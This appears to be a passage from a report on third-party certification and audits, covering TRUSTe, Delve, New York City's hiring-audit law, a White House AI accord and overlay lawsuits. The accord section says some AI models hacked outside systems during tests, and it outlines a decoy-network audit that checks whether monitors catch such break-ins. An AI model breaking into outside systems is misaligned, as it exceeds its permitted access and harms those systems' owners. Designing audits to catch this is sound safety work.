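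The study used information that neither visitors nor TRUSTe had, collected by SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software gave a different email address to each sign-up form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman then checked about half a million popular sites against the certifiers' membership lists, including that of BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau.

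| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. For a visitor who knew this, seeing the seal would have lowered the estimated chance that a popular site was trustworthy from 97.5 percent to 94.6 percent.

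Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, it attracts companies that visitors would otherwise distrust, since those companies gain the most from it. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and entering an email address there led to 485 messages a week. Another belonged to a maker of advertising software that could disguise itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

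Complex sites can fail automated tests in more ways than simple ones, and may also be more likely to seek a seal. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The link between the seal and untrustworthiness was weaker but still statistically significant. Edelman discloses in the paper that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both statements could be consistent with Edelman's figures. TRUSTe mainly checked whether a site disclosed how it used personal data and kept to what it disclosed, while SiteAdvisor counted spam and spyware. A site that openly reserved the right to share email addresses could pass TRUSTe's check and fail SiteAdvisor's. This is a fair defense of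 TRUSTe's reviewers, but many visitors probably took the seal to mean that a site was safe.

The comparison with BBBOnLine is less certain because it depends on only three untrustworthy sites, so the lower rate could be due to chance. But BBBOnLine's process was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, whereas TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' own assessments. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog, and later closed to new applicants. Careful examination is slow, so a certifier that promises speed may attract most of the business.

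TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006. The 3.4 percent is lower than the 5.4 percent above, probably because the main comparison covered only popular sites. Edelman suggests that respectable founding members gave the seal a reputation that later applicants could profit from. The evidence for the trend is rough, because SiteAdvisor measured the conduct of the early sites years after TRUSTe certified them.

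### The missed annual reviews

In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews between 2006 and January 2013, despite telling the public that it recertified every company each year. If TRUSTe had about 1,500 members throughout those seven years, that is roughly one review in ten. The agency also objected that TRUSTe let websites describe it as a nonprofit after it became a for-profit business in 2008.

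TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Its chief executive expressed regret that the company had not lived up to its own standards. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process, its corporate status or who takes part in its programs.

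The settlement does not confirm Edelman's result, because the FTC did not allege that certified sites were worse than others. The order requires TRUSTe to describe its process honestly, but not to improve it. TRUSTe could have avoided the charge about reviews by promising them only every three years. A buyer should therefore check whether a certifier keeps its promises and whether those promises are strict enough to be useful.

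### What can keep a paid examiner honest

TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year. Suppose a certifier charges $8,000 and an applicant should fail. The certifier loses the fee if it refuses the applicant, but if it approves, it loses money only if somebody exposes the mistake. With a 1 percent chance of exposure, the expected loss exceeds the fee only if exposure would cost more than $800,000. TRUSTe's settlement came to less than $200 for each missed review.

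This calculation leaves out future business. An established certifier that gets caught may lose many clients at once, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. But this deters carelessness only if the people who rely on certificates notice bad ones, and Edelman argues that many people in TRUSTe's audience learned slowly or not at all. Four other checks can help.

To accredit a certifier, a board such as India's NABCB reviews its procedures. US accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports need a license, and other accountants normally review their work every three years. A buyer can look up a certifier or firm in a few minutes. However, the reviewers see only a sample of the audits, and some certifiers issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation.

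Published methods let outsiders judge how demanding an examination was. Edelman could compare TRUSTe with BBBOnLine partly because both published their rules. A certifier of AI products may have to keep its attack prompts secret, but it can still publish the kinds of attack it tried, the number of attempts and the pass mark.

A certifier also needs to be able to refuse or revoke certification, and a buyer can ask how often it does. Twelve percent of TRUSTe's applicants were unsuccessful, but it had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change its practices as a result. Many of the complaints may have been about forgotten passwords or late parcels, but it is hard to believe that all of them were groundless.

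Liability would make errors more expensive for the certifier. TRUSTe's terms forbade users from relying on its certifications, even though the company invited their trust on its members' checkout pages. Edelman proposes that certifiers face negligence claims when they fall below a reasonable standard of care. But certificates would probably cost more, and certifiers might reject unusual but sound applicants.

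AIUC needs these checks more than most certifiers, because it does nearly every job in AIUC-1 certification except the outside audit. Its insurance business might make it stricter, since an insurer that pays for certified agents' costly mistakes has a reason to reject bad agents. That reason would be much weaker if AIUC passed most of the losses on to other insurers, so a buyer should ask who would pay a claim.

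### The allegations against Delve

In the TRUSTe case, the certifier skipped some of its checks. The allegations against Delve are more serious. Delve, founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, ISO certificates and similar documents, and its marketing credits AI for the speed of the process. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the company in *Delve* of producing the appearance of compliance without the substance (deepdelver, 2026). The writer claims to work for a Delve customer and to have compared notes with users at other customers.

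The accusation rests partly on a leak. The writer describes an email warning several hundred customers that a public Google spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports. By the writer's count, 493 of 494 draft reports were nearly identical. The writer alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' test procedures and conclusions before any auditor had reviewed the evidence, and that more than 99 percent of recent customers went through one of two audit firms. Those firms allegedly operated from India behind US shell companies and approved the reports without real checks.

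The writer, whose company used the software, alleges that it offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had not taken place, three invented security incidents and ten standard risks, all of which a customer could accept with a click. A public "trust page" listed security measures before the company had done any work. These included a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, though the company had never had one.

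The price should have been a warning. According to the post, Delve first asked for $15,000 and came down to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test included. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, with nothing left for the auditors.

The count of 493 is less damaging than it sounds, because small software companies often run on the same cloud services and use the same controls, so their reports can share many paragraphs. Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc. Templates are a reasonable explanation for similar system descriptions but a poor one for similar auditors' conclusions, which should depend on what each auditor found. Even a pre-written conclusion in a draft could be placeholder text that the auditor later checks and replaces. To find out whether that happened, an investigator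 would have to compare the drafts with the final reports and the auditors' own working papers.

The accuser admits that their own company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. That gives the accuser a motive to shift blame to Delve, though few people would invent such an admission.

Delve denied the accusations on March 20. According to TechInformed, the company said that it does not conduct audits or issue "fake" SOC 2 reports, and that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions. Customers can use one of these auditors or bring their own. Part of this is compatible with the allegations, since an auditor could sign a report that Delve had largely written. The main dispute is whether the auditors did their own testing, and a signed report doesn't show whether they did.

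### What has happened since

Four days after its denial, Delve offered customers free repeat audits, penetration tests and engagement letters from auditors. An engagement letter shows who hired the auditor and for what work, but not whether the auditor did the work. A repeat audit is more useful if the new auditor has no ties to Delve and takes evidence directly from the customer's systems, since an auditor would learn little from the same ready-made minutes.

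Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with the company. Delve's chief operating officer confirmed this, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. An investor may leave to protect its reputation whether or not an accusation is true.

The post names three AI companies as customers with the same kind of report: Bland, Cluely and Lovable, which makes software that builds apps from written instructions. Inc. reported that Lovable, the dictation company Wispr Flow and the sales-software company 11x had announced that they were moving to Delve's rivals. Their departure shows that they had lost confidence in the certificates or expected their own customers to, but not that their security was poor.

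LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to many different AI models, also decided to replace its documents. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, its chief executive, Dholakia, announced a new SOC 2 Type II examination and ISO 27001 certification with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and a search for independent auditors. The announcement does not mention Delve. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* later confirmed that the SOC 2 report was ready. LiteLLM had suffered a malware attack in March, but this is not evidence that its earlier report was false, because attackers sometimes break into thoroughly audited companies.

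This table separates what the companies have confirmed from what remains an allegation:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Many draft reports were very similar | Delve attributes the similarities to templates |
| Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance | Alleged by the anonymous writer |
| Audit firms approved reports without real checks | Alleged; Delve says the auditors are independent and licensed |
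| Delve issued fake SOC 2 reports | Denied by Delve |
| Y Combinator and Delve parted ways | Confirmed by Delve's chief operating officer |
| Some AI companies moved to competitors | Announced by those companies, according to Inc. |

None of the confirmed events is a finding by a court, regulator or licensing board, but a buyer does not need one before acting. If a guardrail vendor obtained its SOC 2 report through Delve, the buyer can ask for a new report from an auditor that the vendor found independently, and can ask the auditor how many of its last 100 reports listed an exception. If only one honest examination in 20 finds an exception, the chance that 100 reports contain none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so a perfect record is a reason to look elsewhere. The post claims that Delve's salespeople presented such a record as a selling point.

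### New York City's compulsory audits

TRUSTe's and Delve's customers bought their assessments voluntarily, but New York City requires audits of certain automated hiring tools. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using these tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and notify applicants who live in the city. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor.

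The auditor calculates the four-fifths rule's ratio of selection rates for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. Unlike that rule, the law sets no minimum, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although the employer may have broken discrimination law.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. The students found 18 reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit.

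A missing audit does not prove that the other 373 employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes their hiring and do not have to publish the decision, so outsiders do not know how many use a covered tool. If 10 percent of the 391 employers used one, the 18 audits would mean that almost half of those users complied. If 60 percent used one, the compliance rate would be only about 8 percent.

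Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". It probably also skews the set of published audits, because an employer whose tool has poor ratios has more reason to decide that the law does not apply.

A December 2025 review by New York State's Comptroller came closer to measuring enforcement. It examined how the city's consumer protection department had applied the law in its first two years. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. About three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline did not reach the right department.

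The 17 cases are only potential violations, for the same reason that the missing audits are. But borderline judgments can't explain a gap as large as one versus 17, which suggests that the department had not looked closely. Like TRUSTe, it relies on complaints, and applicants who never learn that software produced their scores won't know to complain.

The hiring law improved on TRUSTe by prescribing the calculation, limiting the auditor's other interests and making the results public. Its main weakness is that an employer can avoid the audit by deciding that it does not need one. A city could reduce this problem by requiring large employers to list every automated hiring tool they use and explain any claim that the law does not apply.

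### The White House accord's outside auditors

The largest AI companies are about to hire auditors of their own. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models, the most advanced AI systems: each company's internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports.

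The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company committed to hiring an auditor, forming the internal team and announcing a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

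The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, so auditors may sign contracts without knowing what they will measure. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the standards as "minimum internal standards". If each company writes its own, an auditor could truthfully report that two companies met their standards even though one company's were much weaker. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

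A company could also meet the December deadline and announce in January that it has "an independent safety auditor" before that auditor has tested anything. The claim would be true, but many readers would take it to mean that someone had checked its models.

Even so, the accord asks for the right kind of work. The external auditor is supposed to assess whether controls work, not just whether they exist. One of the accord's aims is to stop models from hacking outside systems, as several did during tests this year. To test the controls for this, an auditor could build a closed network with a decoy company on it and give a model 50 tasks that tempt it to break into the decoy. The auditor would then count the break-ins and check how many the developer's monitors detected. If the model broke in 20 times and the monitors detected 14, those two figures would be far more useful than a statement that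 monitoring is in place.

The accord creates no legal duties. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and wants AI companies to police themselves. The FTC may still be able to act against a signatory that advertises an audit that never took place, as it did against TRUSTe for advertising reviews that TRUSTe had skipped.

### Proposals for independent audits of frontier AI

Advocates of independent auditing want more than a contract between a developer and a firm it chooses. Under one proposal, auditors would examine the developer's whole organization, including its security, the AI systems it uses internally and how it makes safety decisions. An auditor who tests only a released chatbot would miss a stronger model that the developer's staff already use.

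The scheme would also grade audits by "AI Assurance Levels", which specify what an auditor can and cannot conclude from each kind of audit. All frontier developers would start at the first level, and the most advanced would soon aim for the second. Under these grades, an audit based on two weeks of interviews would no longer carry the same label as one based on months of access to internal systems.

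Supporters of independent auditing accept that there are too few qualified auditors, that nobody yet oversees them properly, and that the rules on liability are unclear. The shortage alone could undermine independence, because a firm with the necessary skills may depend on two or three developers for most of its income. Its staff may also hope to work for one of those developers.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) provides strong evidence that changing who hires and rechecks auditors can make their reports more honest. The experiment took place in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading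 met the limit, and the factories then reduced their emissions. Repeat measurements might be less effective against a careless AI auditor, because the safety of an AI model is harder to measure than pollution.

A central fund for AI audits would still need somebody to run it. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that US allies would be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as an arbiter of international standards. It adds that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear.

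A government examiner that doesn't need developers' money may still need politicians' approval. The US government tests AI models through a center in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

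The next table compares how the three arrangements would deal with the weaknesses in the earlier cases.

| Weakness | New York City's law | White House accord | Proposed frontier audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The examined company chooses and pays | Remains, with limits on the auditor's other interests | Remains | Reduced if auditors have real oversight; removed only if someone else chooses and pays |
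| No common standard | Fixes the calculation but sets no pass mark | Internal standards due January 31, 2027 | Common levels of assurance |
| Companies can avoid examination | Employers decide whether the law covers them | Only the six signatories are committed | Incentives meant to reach all frontier developers |
| Outsiders cannot see the results | Employers must post a summary | Reports go to a board committee | Depends on the rules for publication |
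| Careless examiners lose little | Penalties fall on employers | No legal penalty | Clear liability rules, still to be written |

The six companies in the accord could overcome several of these weaknesses without a new law by adopting one shared standard, letting an outside body assign the auditors, and publishing a summary of each report, including failed tests. They have already agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. When they name their auditors, readers can check who chose each firm, what else it sells to the company, which models it may test, and whether it can publish results the company dislikes.

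## What the lawsuits show about protection and liability

The last check is who pays when a product fails. accessiBe sold its overlay partly as protection from lawsuits. Disabled people now bring more than a thousand suits a year against companies with overlays on their websites, and a few of those companies have sued the vendors.

### How many of the sued websites had overlays

UsableNet's *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report* counts 5,114 US lawsuits in 2025 over inaccessible websites, apps and videos. Its monthly figures for companies that already used a "widget" (an overlay or similar tool) add up to 1,416, or about 28 percent of the suits. UsableNet's *ADA Accessibility Lawsuit Tracker* (2026) lists 114 such companies among 444 suits in March 2026, or 26 percent. The two pages give different descriptions of the courts they cover, so the small drop means little.

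These counts are enough to refute any promise that an overlay prevents lawsuits. UsableNet, which competes with overlay vendors, goes further and concludes that widgets "do not reduce legal risk", but establishing that also requires knowing what share of comparable websites use overlays.

Suppose there are 100,000 comparable websites and each of the 5,114 suits concerned a different one. The table shows what the same lawsuit figures would mean if 10 percent or 40 percent of these sites had overlays.

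| | 10% have overlays | 40% have overlays |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with overlays | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Suits against them | 1,416 | 1,416 |
| Suits per 1,000 sites with overlays | 142 | 35 |
| Suits per 1,000 sites without overlays | 41 | 62 |

If 10 percent of comparable sites have overlays, those sites face lawsuits at about 3.4 times the rate of the others, but if 40 percent have them, the rate is only a little more than half that of the others. The assumed total of 100,000 sites does not affect this ratio, which is *s*(1 − *u*) / (*u*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the share of suits against sites with overlays and *u* is the share of all comparable sites that have them. The two rates are equal when *u*, like *s*, is 28 percent.

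UsableNet's figures do not include *u*. accessiBe advertises that more than 100,000 websites use its product, but that total covers only one vendor and does not include the number of similar sites without an overlay.

An average for the whole web would not help much either. Online shops and food businesses received 91 percent of the 2025 suits. They probably buy overlays more often than schools and bloggers do, so a web-wide average would be too low and would make overlays look riskier than they are. A researcher could get a better figure by searching the page code of a random sample of US online shops for the vendors' scripts.

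Even the correct value of *u* would not prove that overlays cause lawsuits or deter them. In 2025, 1,427 suits were against companies that had already faced one. If a shop is first sued in March, installs an overlay in response in April and is sued again in September, the September suit counts as one against an overlay user. Sites with overlays may also have had more faults to begin with.

Some overlay customers believe that the product attracts lawsuits. A complaint against accessiBe, quoted in Feingold's *New Class Action Lawsuit against AccessiBe* (2024), alleges that an overlay signals to plaintiffs that the owner has taken a flawed shortcut. This is plausible, because a lawyer could look for the vendor's script as easily as a researcher could. But the allegation also helps the customer's case, and the number of lawsuits neither supports nor refutes it.

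### Why the counts differ

Other trackers report quite different totals. *Who gets sued* (LoPresti, 2026) compares them on behalf of a company that sells accessibility audits. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw counted 3,117 website suits in 2025 in federal courts alone. EcomBack found 3,948 in federal and state courts. UsableNet includes apps and videos, and its own tracker page gives a total of 4,928 for the year, not 5,114. None of the three explains whether it double-counts cases that appear in both state and federal court.

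Probably about a quarter of the sued sites had overlays. The sources agree more closely on this share than on the totals, which are not reliable. EcomBack found widgets on 983 of its 3,948 sites, or 25 percent, compared with UsableNet's 28 percent. LoPresti also cites UsableNet's figures for June 2026, which are 97 out of 363, or 27 percent.

The share of sued sites found to use overlays depends heavily on how a tracker detects them. *Monthly Website Accessibility Lawsuit Recap* (2025) reports overlays on 1 percent of sued sites in September 2025 and 42 percent in October. Website owners cannot have changed their habits that much in a month. The tracker probably changed its method, in which case its low figures for earlier months are useless.

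EcomBack's count also gives a rough idea of the risk to a single customer. Even if all 983 sites had belonged to accessiBe's 100,000 customers, fewer than one customer in 100 would have been sued that year. The risk varies widely, because customers outside the United States face little risk from US disability law and large shops face a great deal. UsableNet reports that 36 percent of the top 500 online retailers were sued at least once in 2025. It explains that plaintiffs need a believable reason for visiting a site, which is easier to show for a well-known shop.

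### What settlements required of overlay users

Most of these lawsuits never reach a ruling. According to a webinar title on UsableNet's tracker page, 95 percent settled in one recent year. Settlement terms are usually private, but a few have become public.

In *Murphy v. Eyebobs, LLC* (2021), Anthony Hammond Murphy, who is blind, sued an online eyewear shop that used accessiBe's overlay. Level Access, which sells accessibility audits and repairs, describes several of his complaints. His screen reader did not announce a pop-up offering 10 percent off, so he would have paid more than a sighted customer. It also skipped the products' star ratings. Murphy alleged that the overlay itself made matters worse, because some screen-reader users got stuck after opening the shop's accessibility statement.

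Under the proposed settlement, Eyebobs agreed to pay $16,000 toward Murphy's legal fees. It also had to hire an accessibility consultant within six months and finish an audit within nine. Within 18 months it had to train its web staff, change how it prioritized repairs and offer support to blind customers during business hours. The agreement also covered the company's mobile apps, which a website overlay does not affect. Eyebobs therefore had to pay for the human work that the overlay was supposed to make unnecessary, in addition to its own legal fees and its contribution to Murphy's.

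Later in 2021, the human resources company ADP, which had used an AudioEye overlay, settled with blind employees who had sued it. Their agreement specifies that overlays like those AudioEye and accessiBe then offered "will not suffice to achieve Accessibility". That sentence binds only the parties and concerns the products of 2021, but it shows what the plaintiffs' lawyers thought of overlays and what ADP was willing to sign.

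Neither settlement establishes that the overlay failed, since a company may settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more. Murphy's allegations are specific enough to check, but no judge had to decide whether they were true.

### When repairs end a lawsuit

Plaintiffs who win under the part of the ADA that covers private businesses can get a court order that requires access, but no damages for past violations, according to National Law Review's *ADA Website Accessibility Claim Dismissed as Moot Based on Retailer’s Remediation Efforts* (2026). If the owner has already repaired the site, a federal court may therefore have nothing left to order, and the claim becomes "moot". State and city laws may allow damages.

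Under the test in *Jones v. Moscot.com, LLC* (Oetken, 2026), the website owner must show that it has completely removed the effects of the alleged violation and that there is no reasonable expectation that the violation will recur. This is a heavy burden, partly because websites change all the time.

Clay Lee Jones, who is legally blind, tried to buy sunglasses from Moscot's website in June 2024. He later sued, alleging that missing alt text, unannounced pop-ups and functions that worked only with a mouse had prevented the purchase. Moscot had been working with Level Access since May 2023. After the suit, Level Access tested the site with the same screen reader and operating system as Jones and found no barrier to buying the sunglasses. It found one minor fault, which Moscot fixed.

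Moscot gave the court its contract with Level Access, the test report and a declaration from its head of e-commerce. Jones submitted no evidence in reply and argued, under the wrong procedural rule, that Judge Oetken should ignore Moscot's. Oetken dismissed the federal claim as moot.

Commentators have treated this as a reward for good work, and *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* (2026) calls it proof that "doing the work pays off". The missing reply may have mattered just as much. In a similar case, *Toro v. Medbar*, a motorcycle dealer's only evidence was an affidavit from its general manager saying that the faults were fixed and would not return. The blind plaintiff produced no new evidence, and the judge dismissed the case. Accessibility consultant Ken Nakata thinks the judge should have asked for fuller arguments first, according to a discussion published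 by Equal Entry.

Two New York cases in which the owners relied on accessiBe went the other way:

| Case | The owner's evidence | The plaintiff's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Angeles v. Grace Products* (2021) | Documents about its partnership with accessiBe | A witness's affidavit | The case continued |
| *Quezada v. U.S. Wings* (2021) | Three accessiBe audits that found the site compliant | Allegations that barriers remained | The case continued |
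| *Toro v. Medbar* | A manager's affidavit | No new evidence | Dismissed |
| *Jones v. Moscot* (2026) | A declaration, an audit contract and a test report | No evidence | Dismissed |

In these four cases, the plaintiff's response predicts the result better than the quality of the owner's evidence does. Medbar won even though its evidence was thinner than U.S. Wings's three audits. If Jones had paid another expert to test the checkout page, Moscot might have had to keep litigating. But the expert would have needed to find a barrier, which is harder on a site whose owner has spent two years looking for them.

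Moscot's victory is also incomplete. Oetken left Jones free to bring the New York City claim in state court, and Egan, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, points out that Jones could file an amended complaint in the same case.

### The ruling that accessiBe cites

accessiBe has a court decision in its favor too. David Hidalgo, a New York plastic surgeon, used accessWidget on his practice's website when a visitor named Erkan sued. The federal court for the Eastern District of New York dismissed the case. accessiBe's *A court’s landmark ruling affirmed accessWidget’s role in advancing accessibility* presents this as recognition of the product.

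The passage that accessiBe quotes is narrower than its headline. The judge listed several measures, ending with "the site's use of an accessibility widget", and found them sufficient to remove any reasonable expectation that the alleged faults would recur. This is half of the mootness test that Oetken applied to Moscot, and a court can resolve it without deciding whether the whole site conforms to WCAG.

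By accessiBe's own account, the improvements also included better alt text, clearer navigation labels and changes to the menu, and Hidalgo had promised to keep monitoring the site. The company credits accessWidget with part of this work. The ruling therefore supports the idea that an overlay can contribute to a defense when the owner has dealt with the faults in the complaint. It offers little support to a shop that has only installed the overlay, because the judge did not have to consider such a case.

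accessiBe adds that no customer has ever lost a court case because accessWidget failed to meet accessibility standards. That may be true, but Eyebobs did not lose in court either. It settled, and still paid $16,000 and agreed to rebuild its accessibility program.

### Customers that sued their vendors

When visitors cannot use a site, they normally sue its owner, who then has to recover any losses from the vendor. The owner can do this within the same lawsuit. When Sylinia Jackson sued Urbani Truffles, the company brought accessiBe into the case as a third-party defendant. The docket on PacerMonitor (2025) records a consent decree (a court-approved settlement) on February 3, 2025.

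Other owners have filed their own suits. Tribeca Skin Center, a New York medical practice, bought a $490-a-year subscription to accessWidget in August 2022 and renewed it a year later. In January 2024, a blind person sued the practice over its website. That June, the practice sued accessiBe on behalf of itself and other customers in *Sherwin K. Parikh MD, P.C. v. Accessibe, Inc* (2024). A music shop and a maker of safety equipment later joined as plaintiffs.

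All three businesses had asked accessiBe for the legal support it had promised. According to Silktide, accessiBe gave them an audit report listing their sites as compliant, told them the lawsuits were therefore invalid, and referred them to outside lawyers they would have to pay themselves.

accessiBe asked the court to dismiss the customers' case. Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled on March 31, 2026. The title of *Two SDNY Decisions* puts this in the same week as the Moscot decision, but Oetken signed that on March 5. Castel held that the customers had accepted accessiBe's terms of service when they signed up, and dismissed most of their claims. The warranty claim failed because the overlay is a service, while the law they relied on covers goods. The claim under New York's consumer-protection statute failed because accessiBe sells to businesses.

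The main contract claim survived. It rests on accessiBe's promise that the overlay would make customers' sites fully conform to WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. accessiBe's terms offered the product "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of six months of subscription fees or $50. But under New York law, a company cannot use a nominal cap to avoid liability for its own gross negligence. *Two SDNY Decisions in One Week Show Courts Are Done Messing around* reports that Castel found the gross negligence allegation plausible because of what accessiBe's own testers had reportedly found on customers' sites.

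Castel has not decided whether accessiBe was grossly negligent, and the customers still have to prove their case. On a motion of this kind, the judge assumes that the customers' factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then give them a remedy. Midpage's *Sherwin K. Parikh MD, P.C. v. Accessibe, Inc* (2025), a summary of an earlier order, notes that neither side had obtained documents or testimony from the other by June 2025. Castel noted accessiBe's settlement with the FTC but gave it no weight in the decision.

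A florist's suit against another vendor, UserWay, has followed a similar course in Delaware. BloomsyBox, which sells flowers only through its website, subscribed to UserWay's overlay in July 2023. That December, a disabled customer who could not use the site sued BloomsyBox. The florist accuses UserWay of misrepresenting what the overlay does.

In February 2026, a magistrate judge recommended letting the florist pursue two claims, one under Delaware's Consumer Fraud Act and the other for negligent misrepresentation. The recommendation has no effect unless the district judge accepts it. In *Another Web Access Overlay Company Sued by a Small Business* (2025), Feingold, a disability rights lawyer who has long opposed overlays, expected the district judge to accept it and the exchange of evidence to take a long time.

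Castel dismissed similar claims in New York. He held that the state's consumer law did not protect accessiBe's business customers, and that their negligent misrepresentation claim duplicated the contract claim. The results differ partly because the states' laws differ. The law that governs a $490 subscription may therefore decide whether a small business has a case, but few small businesses will have checked which state's law applies.

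### What a liability cap leaves the buyer to pay

Suppose a small shop buys accessWidget for $490 a year under the terms in the Parikh case, and a blind customer then sues. The shop settles and pays $16,000 toward the customer's legal fees, as Eyebobs did. Its own lawyer charges $10,000, and a developer charges $15,000 to repair the site. The last two figures are hypothetical.

The shop would have needed an accessible site whether or not it bought the overlay, so a court might not count the $15,000 repair as a loss that the overlay caused. The shop could reply that accessiBe had promised an accessible site for $490. Excluding the repair, the loss is $26,000.

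Six months of fees come to $245, which is more than $50, so accessiBe would owe the shop at most $245. That is 0.9 percent of the loss, and the shop would pay at least the other $25,755. If the repair counts as part of the loss, accessiBe's share falls to 0.6 percent.

The cap also reduces what the vendor gains by improving its product. If 1 percent of customers are sued each year and the vendor pays each of them $245, it spends an average of $2.45 per customer, or half a percent of the subscription price, which is hardly enough to hire testers. A cap this low removes most of the pressure that liability puts on sellers in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model.

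If the customers in the Parikh case prove gross negligence, the cap will not protect accessiBe, and the shop could try to recover the full $26,000. Few lawyers would take such a complicated case for that amount, so the plaintiffs want to represent other customers too. If 1,000 customers were in the shop's position, the claims would total $26 million, or 26 times what accessiBe paid to settle with the FTC. The plaintiffs would first need the court's permission to proceed as a class.

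### Who can sue over an AI product, and how they would know

A blind customer who cannot reach the "Pay" button knows immediately that something is wrong. Jones could tell the court which sunglasses he had tried to buy and on what date. The ADA gave him the right to sue, and it lets courts order a losing defendant to pay the plaintiff's lawyer, so many people can afford to bring such cases.

People harmed by an AI system often have neither advantage. Texas, for example, leaves enforcement of its AI act to the attorney general. An injured person usually has to rely on older laws, and which one applies depends on the harm.

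Wrong advice is the simplest case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could apply for the discount after traveling, which the airline's policy did not allow. He had kept a screenshot, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The bank customer who relied on a 60-day overdraft waiver would be in much the same position and would learn of the mistake from the next statement.

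A rejected job applicant sees only the rejection. A woman would need other applicants' scores, which she has no right to see, to discover that the parcel company's tool gives women lower scores. The notices and explanations that the EU and Colorado will require should help applicants find out that software was involved, but they will be less useful for showing a pattern across thousands of people.

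Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and every company turned him down. One rejection reportedly arrived within an hour, in the middle of the night. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that he could try to hold Workday liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025, the judge let the age claim go forward as a collective action for other older applicants. Neither of these early rulings established that the software discriminates.

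In the overlay cases, Jones and Murphy sued the shops, and an overlay vendor came into the dispute only if its customer pursued it. If the agency argument against Workday succeeds, applicants will be able to sue the vendor of a hiring tool directly, and a liability cap in the vendor's contract with an employer will not limit what the vendor owes them. The argument fits a product that ranks applicants on an employer's behalf better than it fits a guardrail that only checks messages.

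### Guardrails and certificates as a defense

Neither the Air Canada decision nor these two Workday rulings depended on a guardrail or a certificate. Air Canada argued that the correct policy appeared elsewhere on its website, and the tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. A bank that cited its guardrail as a defense would have the same difficulty, because a content filter would have let the wrong answer through.

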